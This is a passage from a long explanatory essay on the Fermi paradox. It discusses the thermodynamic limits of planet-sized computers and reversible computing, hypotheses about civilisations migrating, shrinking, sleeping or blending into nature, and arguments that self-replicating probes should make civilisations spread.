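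That estimate is generous. The radius depends on the fourth power of temperature, so a modest cut in $T$ shrinks it greatly. In 1999 Sandberg took 1,000 K as a plausible maximum, which reduces the brain-like sphere from 2 km to about 12 metres and limits a planet to only 0.03 watts per cubic metre.

Engineers could shed more heat than a bare surface can by pumping coolant through the interior and spreading the heat over radiators much larger than the planet. But the pipes take up room, and as the machine grows, more of each added layer has to carry heat from below. In Sandberg's model, the volume left for computing eventually grows only with the square of the radius. Coolant pipes would fill more than 99 per cent of a sphere 1 km in radius running quantum-dot logic at top speed.

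### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer need not erase any. Ordinary addition loses information, because a result of 6 could have come from 2 and 4 or from 1 and 5. If the machine keeps one of the two numbers along with the sum, it can recover the other, so no information is lost. Reversible computing builds every step this way, so that the machine could run backwards from its output to its input.

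Landauer doubted that this could help with real work. According to *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), he argued in 1961 that most computation would have to include many irreversible steps. A machine that never erased would presumably fill its memory with intermediate results. But in 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to convert any program into a reversible one. The converted program runs forwards, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs backwards, which removes the intermediate results by undoing the steps that produced them instead of erasing them. This takes somewhat more memory and time.

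A reversible circuit still wastes some energy, but the waste per second falls with the square of its speed. Sandberg slows his quantum-dot machine to 3 per cent of full speed, which cuts the heat by a factor of 1,000 and raises the largest radius from 470 metres to 470 km. The larger machine has a billion times the volume, so it does about 30 million times as much computing even though each part runs about 32 times slower. On the same scaling, a machine with a radius of 6,000 km would have to run at just under 1 per cent of full speed.

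Slowing the machine down lets larger regions stay in step, but the machine as a whole is still less unified than a smaller, faster one. With cycles 32 times longer, each of these regions can be 32 times wider. The machine is 1,000 times wider, though, so it contains about 30,000 times as many of them.

A large computer's power supply and waste heat must both pass through its surface. The output of an irreversible computer therefore grows only in proportion to its surface area, and beyond a certain size its interior is useful only for storage. Earley found that the output of the best possible reversible computer scales as $\sqrt{AV}$, where $A$ is its surface area and $V$ its volume. Doubling the radius multiplies the irreversible machine's output by 4 and the reversible machine's by about 5.7, while the volume grows eightfold. The same law holds for quantum computers and at every planetary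 scale, since gravity changes it only for machines a few times as wide as the Earth's orbit.

Small versions of some of this technology now exist. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) moved bits around a superconducting ring using less energy per step than the Landauer limit, at up to about 1.4 billion cycles a second. That ring only moves bits, which erases no information. A second ring, containing parts meant for reversible logic, used about 16 times the limit. In August 2025 Vaire Computing, a company Earley co-founded, tested the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recycles energy, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Silicon of this kind still moves thousands of $k_BT$ at every logic step, according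 to Loss (2026) in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*. He proposes using electron spins instead and calculates that such gates could fall below the limit.

### The errors that remain

No machine is perfectly reversible, because it has to correct its mistakes. Correcting a mistake erases information by mapping several wrong states onto one right state. The astronomer Jason Wright concludes in *Dyson Spheres* (2020) that all computers probably have to use energy for this erasure.

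Sandberg shows how to keep thermal errors rare. A stored bit is like a marble in one of two valleys, and thermal jostling sometimes knocks it over the ridge between them. The chance of that falls exponentially with the height of the ridge $E$, in proportion to $e^{-E/k_BT}$. A reversible machine can use a high ridge without losing extra energy, because it recovers the energy it uses to cross it. Molecular bonds provide ridges of about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which makes the factor about 3 in 100 billion at room temperature but more than one in eight at 3,600 K.

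Memory errors make the most generous figures in the cooling table less realistic. A surface at 3,600 K sheds heat very quickly, but a memory made of molecules at that temperature would be full of errors, and correcting them would produce more heat. In Sandberg's 1999 calculation, the worst temperature for such a machine is about 2,400 K. Below that, cooler machines can be larger, because errors quickly become rarer as the temperature falls.

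A planet-sized brain would work best at an intermediate temperature, because cosmic rays and faults flip bits at any temperature and a very cold surface is slow to radiate the heat from correcting them. Errors from inside the machine, such as those caused by radioactive decay, also increase with its volume, so at some size correcting them produces as much heat as the surface can radiate. Earley shows that reversible machines are then limited by their surface area again, though how large they can grow first depends on how rare such errors are.

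### Zeus

Sandberg's worked example is Zeus, a planet-sized sphere of nearly solid diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km and a mass 1.8 times the Earth's. A surrounding shield keeps out radiation and carries the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power.

The strength of diamond limits the brain's size. The pressure at the centre of a uniform sphere rises with the square of its radius, and Sandberg estimates that carbon bonds give way at about 1.6 × 10¹¹ newtons per square metre. A solid diamond ball reaches that pressure at a radius of 9,760 km, so Zeus is close to the maximum. Halving the density doubles the permitted radius, but a sphere as wide as Jupiter would need to be about half as dense as water. Sandberg concedes that the name "Jupiter brain" is a little misleading.

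Wiring fills more than 99.9 per cent of Zeus. The processing nodes are about 0.3 mm across, the distance light travels in one of their picosecond cycles. Each has about 100 links to other nodes, nearly all of them to neighbours, and one link in 100 goes to a distant part of the planet. Two nodes share each link, so there is half a long link per node. A long link is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick but on average 12,000 km long, so each node's share of the long wiring takes up about 2,200 times as much space as the node. Sandberg puts the nodes on the outside, where they are easiest to cool, in a layer 1,350 metres thick that he calls a cortex.

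Some of his other figures need correcting. He gives Zeus 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, which at the stated size would fill more than 400,000 times the planet's volume. The cortex has room for about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes. At one operation per cycle, they would perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second, compared with the 10⁴⁹ in his paper.

Heat limits Zeus more than space does. Sandberg keeps the whole structure at 4 K, where it can radiate only about 10 billion watts, the output of ten large power stations. That is enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits a second, or about 5,000 for each node. A node running at a trillion cycles a second could therefore erase at most one bit every 200 million cycles.

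Even that assumes the reversible circuits waste no energy. If the nodes gave off as much heat as the quantum-dot logic in Sandberg's 2014 essay, the cortex at full speed would produce more than eight trillion times the heat the planet could shed. Since heat falls with the square of speed, Zeus would have to run nearly three million times slower. At room temperature the same surface would radiate far more heat, so a slowdown of about 400 times would be enough, but the planet would be easier to detect. Larger radiators would help in either case. These rough estimates combine two designs that Sandberg never combined, but they suggest that a cold planet would be nearly idle most of the time.

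### Why not build smaller?

One objection is that nobody would want a planet-sized computer, because a civilisation that wants fast answers should build small machines. Signals cross a machine a tenth as wide in a tenth of the time, and its parts can run hotter. Smaller components also help. A component can't cycle faster than light can cross it, so if its width is halved, it can run up to twice as fast and eight fit in the space of one, for up to sixteen times the computing.

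Wright reaches a similar conclusion about computers powered by starlight. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) finds that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot Dyson sphere, and that nesting shells to reuse waste heat gains little or nothing. Wright is also sceptical of solid planet-sized computers, saying in an IEEE Spectrum article reprinted by StatNano (2024) that one "would just get too hot". Sandberg added that it could implode under its own weight. The article suggests breaking the planet up into a swarm of separate machines around the star instead.

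Sandberg compared such a swarm with Zeus in 1999. It would collect about 3 × 10²⁵ watts of usable power, enough to erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus can at 4 K. But it would be far less unified, because a signal between distant nodes would take 11 minutes on average.

The objection is strongest for a mind that needs to think quickly as a whole, and much weaker for one that needs to know a great deal. Memory capacity grows with mass, and an undisturbed bit gives off heat only when the machine has to correct it. Total computing power also grows with size, even if each part is slow. Sandberg concludes in the essay that asteroid-sized computers would be far easier to build, and that any planet-sized ones "will either be reversible computing, or mostly passive storage rather than processing."

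This counts against the claim that minds merge as they grow. If a civilisation wants speed, physics favours many small, hot machines, and these would not have to act as one mind. Planetary size makes sense for an archive, or for a mind that doesn't need to think fast.

### How fast it would think

The speed of light alone would not make a planet-sized mind slower than a human one. A person takes roughly 100 milliseconds or more to act as a whole, and light travels 30,000 km in 100 milliseconds. Sandberg therefore estimates that a human-like mind could be 30,000 km across, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before signal delays slowed it below human speed. A planet-sized mind could converse with us at a normal pace while its smallest parts performed tens of millions of steps between one planet-wide thought and the next.

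Heat could slow it much more. In the second part of her study, Earley considers how the parts of a large reversible computer communicate. She models molecular computers that jitter forwards and backwards through their calculations, with a slight preference for forwards that she calls the bias, $b$. A part working alone advances at a rate proportional to $b$. Two parts that need to exchange results must reach the meeting point at the same time, and whichever arrives first tends to drift away again, so their exchanges happen at a rate proportional to $b^2$. As the machine grows, each part has less energy and the bias shrinks, until communication between the parts nearly stops.

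In one of her examples, a machine 1 metre in radius, packed with computing molecules 10 nanometres wide that each attempt one step a second, can have a bias of about 0.4. The bias shrinks with the square root of the radius, so at a radius of 6,000 km it is about 0.00016. A molecule working alone would then complete a step about every hour and three quarters, and two molecules would exchange results about once a year. Faster molecules would speed up the solitary work but not the exchanges, because the same limited power would be spread over more attempts.

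Earley offers two methods that could make communication between the machine's parts as fast as their separate work. The machine can limit how many parts communicate at once and give those few a larger share of the energy, or it can use a quantum design that performs its steps one after another. The first method fits Sandberg's hierarchy well, since only a small part of the planet would take part in its top-level thoughts. But it would use scarce energy that the machine also needs for its other work.

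A planet-sized mind could run at anything from our own pace to one at which a single thought takes years. A common explanation for why we haven't detected aliens is that very fast machine civilisations would ignore the outside world because it would seem frozen to them. Sandberg replies that a civilisation arranged as a hierarchy can be as slow as it likes at the top, so the universe might seem motionless to its individual members but move at a convenient speed for the civilisation as a whole.

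Reversible machines have one physical reason to limit what they observe. A machine can undo its own calculations, but it can't undo its observations of an unpredictable world, so it must eventually use energy to erase them. Sandberg remarks that a planet-sized civilisation might choose to ignore the outside altogether, but this would save very little energy. For Zeus at 4 K, the least energy needed to erase a million-bit message from Earth is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and Zeus can shed 10 billion joules of heat every second.

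## Other ways a civilisation might outgrow detection

Several writers propose that old civilisations become undetectable without turning into planet-sized minds. In their versions, civilisations move somewhere cold, shrink, wait for the universe to cool, or blend into nature.

### Moving to the cold

At the 1971 conference where he doubted that anyone could tell an advanced signal from noise, Minsky also suggested that advanced computers would release their heat into the cosmic microwave background, because erasing information takes less energy in colder surroundings. This background is the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and it fills space at a temperature of about 2.7 K.

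Ćirković and Bradbury thought he was wrong in the details but right in principle. A solid object inside a galaxy can't cool to 2.7 K, because starlight warms it. Near the Sun, starlight delivers about a million times as much energy to a dust grain as collisions with gas atoms do, so it sets the limit on how cold an object can get. Starlight weakens with distance from the centre of the Galaxy. Their migration hypothesis is that advanced civilisations gradually move their computers outwards to the cold rim, where they can do more computing with each joule.

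Beyond about 65,000 light-years, nearly all the stars lie further in and the Galaxy behaves like a single distant lamp. If $L$ is its light output and $R$ the distance from its centre, the temperature $T$ of a solid object and the number of bits $I$ it can process with energy $E$ follow

$$T^4 \propto \frac{L}{R^2}, \qquad \frac{I}{E} \propto \frac{1}{T} \propto \sqrt{R}$$

Moving the object four times as far out would halve its temperature and double the computing it could do per joule, until it was as cold as the background radiation.

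Ćirković and Bradbury expected a considerable gain in computing efficiency beyond about 33,000 light-years from the galactic centre, a little further out than the Sun, but their own figures suggest a small one. They put the energy density of starlight near the Sun at less than twice that of the cosmic background. A large, perfectly black object exposed to both would settle at about 3.5 K, so moving it out of the Galaxy would let it compute only about 28 per cent more per joule. The square-root rise in efficiency with distance would also barely begin, because at 65,000 light-years the Galaxy's light is only about a third as strong as the background.

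Leaving its own star would gain a civilisation much more for the effort. An object at the Earth's distance from the Sun is at about 280 K, so moving into interstellar space would cut the energy needed to erase a bit by a factor of about 80. A civilisation could get nearly all the benefit of the cold within a light-year of home.

Exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts, which could damage computers as well as living things, are also much less of a danger near the rim, beyond about 49,000 light-years from the Galaxy's centre. The gas there contains fewer heavy elements. Ćirković and Bradbury count this as an advantage, because stars made those elements by burning hydrogen and wasted most of the energy. A civilisation that starts with fresh hydrogen can make its own heavy elements and keep the energy. Matter runs short farther out, so they expected most advanced civilisations to live in a ring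 around the edge of the Galaxy.

Civilisations in that ring would be small, efficient and hard to find. They would be far from one another and outside the regions that searches have mostly covered. They would also see the Solar System as it was before any civilisation arose here, and would have no particular reason to send it a message.

The whole argument rests on eight assumptions:

1. The Earth and the Solar System are not special.
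2. The laws of physics are the same everywhere.
3. Life, intelligence and civilisations have natural origins.
4. Matter and starlight both thin out towards the edge of the Galaxy.
5. Habitable planets occur only in one zone of the Galaxy, but advanced civilisations can live outside it.
6. Nobody can use wormholes or the like, and travel between stars is possible but slow and expensive.
7. Engineering on scales much larger than a planetary system remains difficult.
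8. Advanced civilisations tend to process information as efficiently as they can.

The last assumption is the most controversial, and without it no one has a reason to move. Even if it is true, *Slysh haloes* (2026), a paper on the waste heat of cold computing, distinguishes two kinds of efficiency. Getting the most computing per kilogram of hardware favours small, hot machines, while getting the most per joule favours large, cold ones. Only a civilisation that runs short of energy before hardware would have a reason to move somewhere cold. It would also need enormous radiators or have to compute very slowly, because cold surfaces shed heat slowly.

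The sixth assumption causes a different problem. Ćirković and Bradbury argue that migration is feasible despite the resources interstellar travel requires, because a postbiological civilisation could cross the Galaxy slowly as stored information. But a civilisation that could send itself to the rim could more easily send a copy of itself to the next star.

The migration hypothesis is about where civilisations compute, and it applies to minds of any size or number. A planet-sized brain could be one of the computers that move.

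### Shrinking

The futurist John Smart proposed instead that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into "inner space", doing more and more with less space, time, energy and matter, until it reaches something like a black hole. He first set out this transcension hypothesis in 2002 and developed it about a decade later. The space news site Universe Today gives an account of it.

Technology has some history of moving this way. The physicist John Barrow pointed out in 1998 that humans have gained far more from mastering small things than large ones. He proposed a scale that runs opposite to Kardashev's, from handling objects of our own size, through genes, molecules and atoms, to manipulating space and time. Smart's end point also has some support from physics, because the parts of Lloyd's ultimate laptop can communicate as fast as they compute only if it is compressed into a black hole.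 A black hole with the mass of the Earth would be about 18 millimetres wide.

Smart gives other reasons a civilisation might seek out black holes. They could supply energy and, in some models, act as powerful lenses. Someone close to one would see the outside universe's future unfold quickly. He also suggests an ethical reason not to broadcast, if only two-way communication adds to the complexity of those involved.

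Smart's key assumption is that all civilisations develop in the same direction. In living things, evolution produces variety, while development takes each embryo through a predictable sequence. Smart thinks the universe both evolves and develops, and that civilisations turn inwards as part of its predictable development. This would answer the non-exclusivity objection, but only if the comparison with living things is sound, and nobody has seen even one civilisation complete the sequence. Smart has published a long list of the hypothesis's assumptions, including that miniaturisation never stops early and that it leads to black holes.

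Even if all of these hold, a civilisation that thinks in a tiny space can still send things out of it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a rational civilisation might keep most of its activity in an efficient local centre while using few resources to send probes, archives and "seed systems" to nearby stars as insurance. That would leave Hart's question unanswered, although such expansion could be hard to see.

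Smart expects observers to notice accidental radio signals stopping on one planet after another as the inhabitants turn inwards. He also expects a "missing planets problem". Planets might be missing for many more ordinary reasons, and a planet that had collapsed into a black hole would still pull on its star even though it no longer dimmed the star's light. The loss of radio signals would be better evidence, but astronomers would first have to detect some.

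The Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek argued from signal delay alone that the most advanced thinkers would keep their technology small, because they would want to be both quick and coherent. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) reproduces the argument from his article in the *Wall Street Journal*. In a computer that runs at ten billion cycles a second, light travels about three centimetres per cycle. If parts of a mind need up-to-date information from each other at every cycle, they can't be much further apart than that. Wilczek also thought that quantum computers would work best in the cold and dark, and that machine civilisations might want to be left alone.

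Sandberg's hierarchy escapes this limit, so a civilisation that tolerates slow thoughts at the top can still build something huge.

A civilisation of small minds need not be small either. The argument doesn't rule out surrounding a star with a trillion three-centimetre thinkers, and their combined waste heat would be as visible as that of any other Dyson sphere. One reader of the Centauri Dreams article objected that a compact brain can have a large body. The article itself points out that a civilisation presumably begins as living creatures with machines that are easy to detect. The sky should hold some civilisations still at that stage, unless it passes very quickly, as Garrett argues with his shrinking window.

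### Waiting

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that old civilisations have already spread widely, secured their resources and gone dormant until the universe gets colder. They called this aestivation, the summer counterpart of hibernation.

The expansion of the universe stretches the cosmic background radiation and cools it. In about 1.4 trillion years, roughly 100 times the universe's present age, its temperature should reach a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by radiation from the cosmic horizon. At that temperature, 10³⁰ times colder than today, the Landauer limit would let a joule erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. By this reckoning, converting the Earth's mass to energy then would power more computing than converting the whole observable universe now.

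In practice, the gain would be much smaller. A machine working near the temperature floor could hardly get rid of its heat. One as large as a supercluster, a group of galaxy clusters hundreds of millions of light-years across, would have to pause for about 100 quadrillion years after every erasure. In the paper's more realistic version, computing starts at 10⁻⁸ K, about 270 billion years from now. At that point, errors from quantum tunnelling overtake errors from heat, and further cooling helps less. A joule would then erase about 270 million times as many bits as it does today, so there would still be a strong incentive to wait.

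Sandberg and colleagues list six assumptions. Some civilisations must have matured long before ours, solved their internal coordination problems, and become able to expand over large volumes and hold their territory against rivals. At least some of them must choose to sleep, and their sleep must be largely invisible. The argument depends on expansion because civilisations that stayed at home and slept could be common without stopping a more impatient one from becoming visible.

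Civilisations that have expanded would have reason to leave automatic guards behind, to keep latecomers and their own restless members from wasting the resources they are saving. The guards might, for instance, stop anyone from launching self-copying probes. One large, old civilisation could silence a whole region this way, and we might live in such a region. The explanation no longer needs every species to think alike, but it does need the guards to work for billions of years without our noticing them.

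A sleeping civilisation is quiet because it has put off most of its thinking. Unlike a planet-sized brain, it might own a supercluster that takes a message 326 million years to cross. The hypothesis also allows for Hart's point about expansion, because under it settlers would have come through long ago, quickly and without leaving much behind.

A difficulty for this idea is that the sleepers should be protecting their resources in the meantime. Starlight is a minor loss for a civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy, because a typical star radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass. For a civilisation that can only fuse hydrogen, the loss is about a tenth of the energy available. Collisions between galaxies are worse, since they can throw gas, stars and dark matter out into intergalactic space. Steering one galaxy clear of a collision over a billion years would give off as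 much light as about 500 trillion Suns. Nobody has seen anything like that, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers near us must care little about conserving dark matter.

In *Hidden universal expansion*, a post announcing the paper, one of its authors asked why sleepers would conceal themselves at all, since their machines should at least be gathering intergalactic gas and stopping stars from drifting out of galaxies.

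### The thermodynamic dispute

Charles Bennett, who showed how to make any program reversible, wrote *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. They argued that the case for waiting rests on a mistake about what computing uses up.

Erasing bits consumes negentropy, the gap between a system's present entropy, or disorder, and the most it could have. It doesn't consume energy, which is conserved. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit at any temperature, though waiting looks attractive because the Landauer limit falls as the surroundings cool.

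Suppose a civilisation owns two equal bodies, one at 400 K and one at 100 K. It runs an ideal heat engine between them and uses the work to pump disorder out of its memory and into the cooler body. The process ends when both bodies reach 250 K. If each body has heat capacity $C$, the number of bits it can erase is

$$N = \frac{S_{\max}-S}{k_B\ln 2} = \frac{C}{k_B\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{250^2}{400\times100} \approx 0.64\,\frac{C}{k_B}$$

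where $S$ is the entropy of the two bodies at the start and $S_{\max}$ their entropy at the end. The temperature of the cosmic background doesn't appear in this, so the civilisation can erase exactly as many bits today as in a trillion years.

According to Bennett and colleagues, the aestivation paper tacitly assumed an energy store that could supply vast amounts of work but absorb no disorder, which left the cosmic background as the only place to put it. They say this confuses energy with free energy, the part that can do work. The real universe is full of things at different temperatures that could take up disorder now.

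They did find circumstances in which waiting pays. Suppose a civilisation has brought everything it owns to one temperature $T_R$ and can draw power only from the difference between that and the background at temperature $T$. The number of bits it can erase is then

$$N = \frac{C}{k_B\ln 2}\left(\frac{T_R}{T}-1-\ln\frac{T_R}{T}\right)$$

which grows roughly in proportion to $1/T$ once the background is much colder. Using up each small drop in temperature as it comes would gain almost nothing, because a drop half as large yields only a quarter as many bits. A patient civilisation would do far better by waiting for the whole fall.

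Even then, the civilisation could postpone the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in an insulated box. As the rest of the universe cooled, the box would stay warmer or could serve as a separate store, and the civilisation could run engines between such boxes for as long as it had matter to build them. Waiting becomes worthwhile only once the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within that matter. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling universe gives civilisations an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible rather than lie low.

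The disagreement predates the paper. In June 2014, Sandberg asked on a mailing list how anyone could reversibly dump a bit into the background radiation. Hanson (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, replied that one swaps it for a bit of known value in a store of negentropy, which works like a large memory full of zeros. Sandberg accepted that some physical stores could do this. The published paper also allows for them, but assumes that making such a store would take work unless nature supplied one. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether nature supplies such stores, and a universe with hot stars in cold space seems to supply plenty.

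Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised the original argument fairly, but he did not concede their criticism, and they say that the original authors should not be taken to endorse their model. The original authors do not seem to have published a rebuttal. On Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader objected that real stores leak, so no erasure is reversible, but later admitted to having misunderstood which resource the critics thought was scarce. The critics left out the finite size of atoms and some features of an expanding universe, and they allowed that a more realistic treatment might undermine both sides' arguments.

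The paper that proposed the original hypothesis also briefly mentions a way to avoid the wait. The largest black holes are already far colder than the cosmic microwave background. One with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K. If a civilisation could use such a black hole as a heat sink, it could get much of the benefit without waiting.

The argument that holds up best is that a civilisation might run slowly. Hanson, in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, notes that a computing step wastes less negentropy if it takes longer, so aliens might well prefer to compute slowly. But they should start at once, and they would need to stay active enough to watch for attackers. *Slysh haloes* makes a similar point about a dormant civilisation, whose infrastructure would still have to monitor, maintain and compute in the present. A slow, watchful civilisation would be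 fainter than a fast one, though not necessarily dark.

### Blending in

The Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder adapted Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. In Schroeder's version, which The Technium's *Undetectable Technology* discusses, such technology "is indistinguishable from Nature." Searches for extraterrestrials mostly target waste, such as stray heat, light and radio. If successful civilisations learn to waste nothing, these searches will fail however many civilisations there are.

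Schroeder's argument for this, in *The invisibility of advanced civilizations*, is economic. It starts from ecosystem services, the useful work that nature does for free. The forests around Toronto filter the region's water more cheaply than any treatment plant could, which was a key reason for banning development there. Nature can also do part of a calculation. A baseball player catches a high ball without solving equations, by running so that the ball stays at a fixed angle above the horizon. A cockroach escapes a swinging shoe in a similar way, through a mechanism that links air movement and shadow directly to its legs.

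Schroeder combines the two ideas. A settlement that lives entirely on ecosystem services leaves no mark on its surroundings, and one that uses natural processes for its computing saves the energy that purpose-built computers would use. A civilisation that did both thoroughly would be "invisible by definition." He therefore regards a Dyson sphere as a projection of the twentieth century's preoccupation with energy. On this view, a planet-sized brain would be just as misguided, since it replaces nature with purpose-built computing matter when nature could do some of the computing.

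Thermodynamics doesn't rule this out. A planet returns to space roughly all the sunlight it absorbs, whether or not someone has used the energy first, so a civilisation living on that sunlight could leave the planet's total heat unchanged. The astronomer Avi Loeb told Universe Today that even the most advanced civilisation can't avoid producing waste, but this waste heat doesn't have to add to the total. Such a civilisation could never use more energy than its planet absorbs, however, so the argument works only for civilisations that stop growing at about Type I on the Kardashev scale.

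The argument about computing is weaker. The outfielder's trick works because the ball's path already contains the answer he needs. A forest offers no such shortcut for factoring a large number, so a civilisation that wanted to compute something unrelated to its surroundings would still have to build a machine. Schroeder's examples show that using nature often takes fewer resources than building a machine, but not that it always does. A civilisation that only mostly blended in might still be visible.

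He argues that new planets and empty space offer few or no ecosystem services, so a civilisation travelling there would have to rely on obvious technology. He concludes that a spacefaring civilisation would be visible only between its worlds, and would become harder to see there too as it adapted to space.

### What an observer would see

These proposals all predict that radio searches will mostly fail, so a failed radio search can't tell them apart. Other observations might.

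| Version | What an observer should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Migration to the cold | Large engineering works at the rims of the Milky Way and other spiral galaxies, best seen in the infrared | Old civilisations computing close to their stars |
| Transcension | Accidental signals that stop, one planet at a time, and fewer planets than expected | An old civilisation that is still expanding |
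| Small, fast thinkers | Almost nothing, apart from a few noisy young civilisations | A very large machine thinking as one mind |
| Aestivation | Galaxies that lose less matter than they should, and unusually massive groups of galaxies | Galaxies losing matter that sleepers could cheaply have saved |
| Blending into nature | Planets that look natural, with visible technology only in the space between them | Planets giving off more heat than nature can account for |

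## The opposing view: growth makes civilisations spread

A civilisation that moves to the cold, shrinks or goes to sleep is hidden only if it also stops sending things to other stars. Critics of the planet-sized brain hypothesis think growth makes a civilisation less likely to stop. If it can build a computer the size of a planet, it can presumably build a small machine that copies itself, and it has vastly more energy than the machine needs to reach another star.

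### Tipler's machines

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler gave this argument its best-known form. Hart had imagined living settlers, but Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, replaced them with machines. The biologist Leonard Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, noted that this removed the cost of keeping a crew alive and the risk of losing it.

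Tipler's machine is a universal constructor, which can build anything it has instructions for, including itself. It reaches a star, mines local material, makes copies and sends them on to other stars. The civilisation pays only for the first one. Tipler assumed a constructor about as intelligent as a human, which he said experts expected within a century. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he estimated that such machines could explore or settle the Galaxy in under 300 million years using the rockets of his day, for an initial investment smaller than the cost of running a 10-megawatt microwave beacon for several hundred years.

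Advocates of SETI had proposed such beacons, so the comparison was relevant. Running one for 300 years takes about 26 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $2.6 billion at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A civilisation that could afford to run a beacon could therefore afford to send a machine instead. Tipler's 300 million years is much longer than Hart's crossing time of 650,000 years, but it is still far shorter than the head start of nearly 2 billion years that a typical Earth-like planet may have had.

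In a later essay, *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler assumed that intelligent life inevitably expands off its home planet and never stops. This is a much stronger assumption than he needed, because his machines would be here if one species had launched them once, long enough ago, and they had kept working.

Tipler (1982) divided his critics' objections into technical ones and ones about the sociology of aliens. The technical objections have weakened a little since then. *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* describes work on 3D printing whole robots from extraterrestrial materials, and argues that if we are a typical species and are already developing self-copying machines, others should have developed them long ago.

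The sociological objections have held up better. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, recount how Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that self-copying probes would be so dangerous and hard to control that nobody would build them. Others added that the copies would mutate, evolve and prey on one another as living things do. The danger is real, but it answers Tipler only if every civilisation that could build such probes recognised it and chose not to build them. The mutation argument doesn't help much either, because a probe that has escaped its makers' control could be harder to stop.

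According to Universe Today's *David Kipping has a new take on the existence of advanced life*, the astronomer David Kipping models an "artificial infection". This could be a colonisation programme, an engineered germ or a self-reproducing machine, so his model does not depend on a particular machine.

### Six hours of sunlight

Tipler's machines spread through one galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked what it would take to send such a machine to every galaxy a civilisation could ever reach. Intergalactic space is almost empty, so a longer trip takes more time but hardly any more energy.

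The part of their probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. They justify this by comparing it to a one-gram acorn, which is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making acorns. They also run the calculations for a 500-tonne version, based on a cautious design from 1980. The rest of the probe is a rocket for slowing down on arrival. Fixed launchers at home, such as magnetic guns, provide the initial speed, so the probe doesn't have to carry fuel for it.

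The energy for the launches comes from a Dyson swarm made out of the planet Mercury. Robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to throw material into orbit. They build solar collectors from this material, which supply more power for faster mining. If each batch of collectors takes five years to make, the whole planet is dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

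| Rocket used to slow down | Cruising speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g version | Launch time, 500 t version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times are for a swarm that devotes its entire output to the project, turns a third of the Sun's light into usable power, and loses half of that power in the launchers. A civilisation that spread the launches over a million years would need only a tiny share of that output.

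Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest parts of the design are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. They calculate that about 31 launches would get one probe to the farthest target, and round this up to 40. The number of launches needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. The slower probes are much less sensitive to dust.

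By the same calculation, probes launched two billion years ago and travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. An explanation of why nobody has arrived must therefore cover all the civilisations in those galaxies as well as in our own.

Armstrong and Sandberg reject explanations based on alien motives because such explanations rely on "a uniformity of motive". Human societies already include people who would launch such a project if they could, including some religious groups, space enthusiasts and philosophers who want to fill the universe with happy lives. As a civilisation's energy supply grows, ever smaller groups have enough energy for a launch. Some would go just to escape, and at these speeds nobody could catch them. Rulers who wanted to prevent escapes would have to get there first. Even a civilisation that had no use for other galaxies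 might occupy them to stop a rival from doing so.

That last motive is the most awkward for the planet-sized brain hypothesis, because even a mind with no interest in the outside world could fear attack. It could gain some protection using the energy of a few hours' sunlight.

### Whatever spreads takes over

Hanson's version of the argument relies on selection, so it doesn't depend on what civilisations typically want. On Earth, species, cultures and organisations have tended to spread into new territory whenever they could, and selection has repeatedly favoured behaviour that helped them do so. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of civilisations ever expand, but those few end up with most of the territory. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call a civilisation loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the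 space it occupies, and quiet if it fails at least one of these tests.

In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson passes on a reader's illustration of the idea. If an alien probe had photographed the Earth once a century for the past million years, empires would have risen and fallen between pictures, but the last hundred pictures would show one species steadily converting the planet to its own use. The example is somewhat selective, since it uses the only species we know to have done this.

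The model built on this argument has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from something we can observe.

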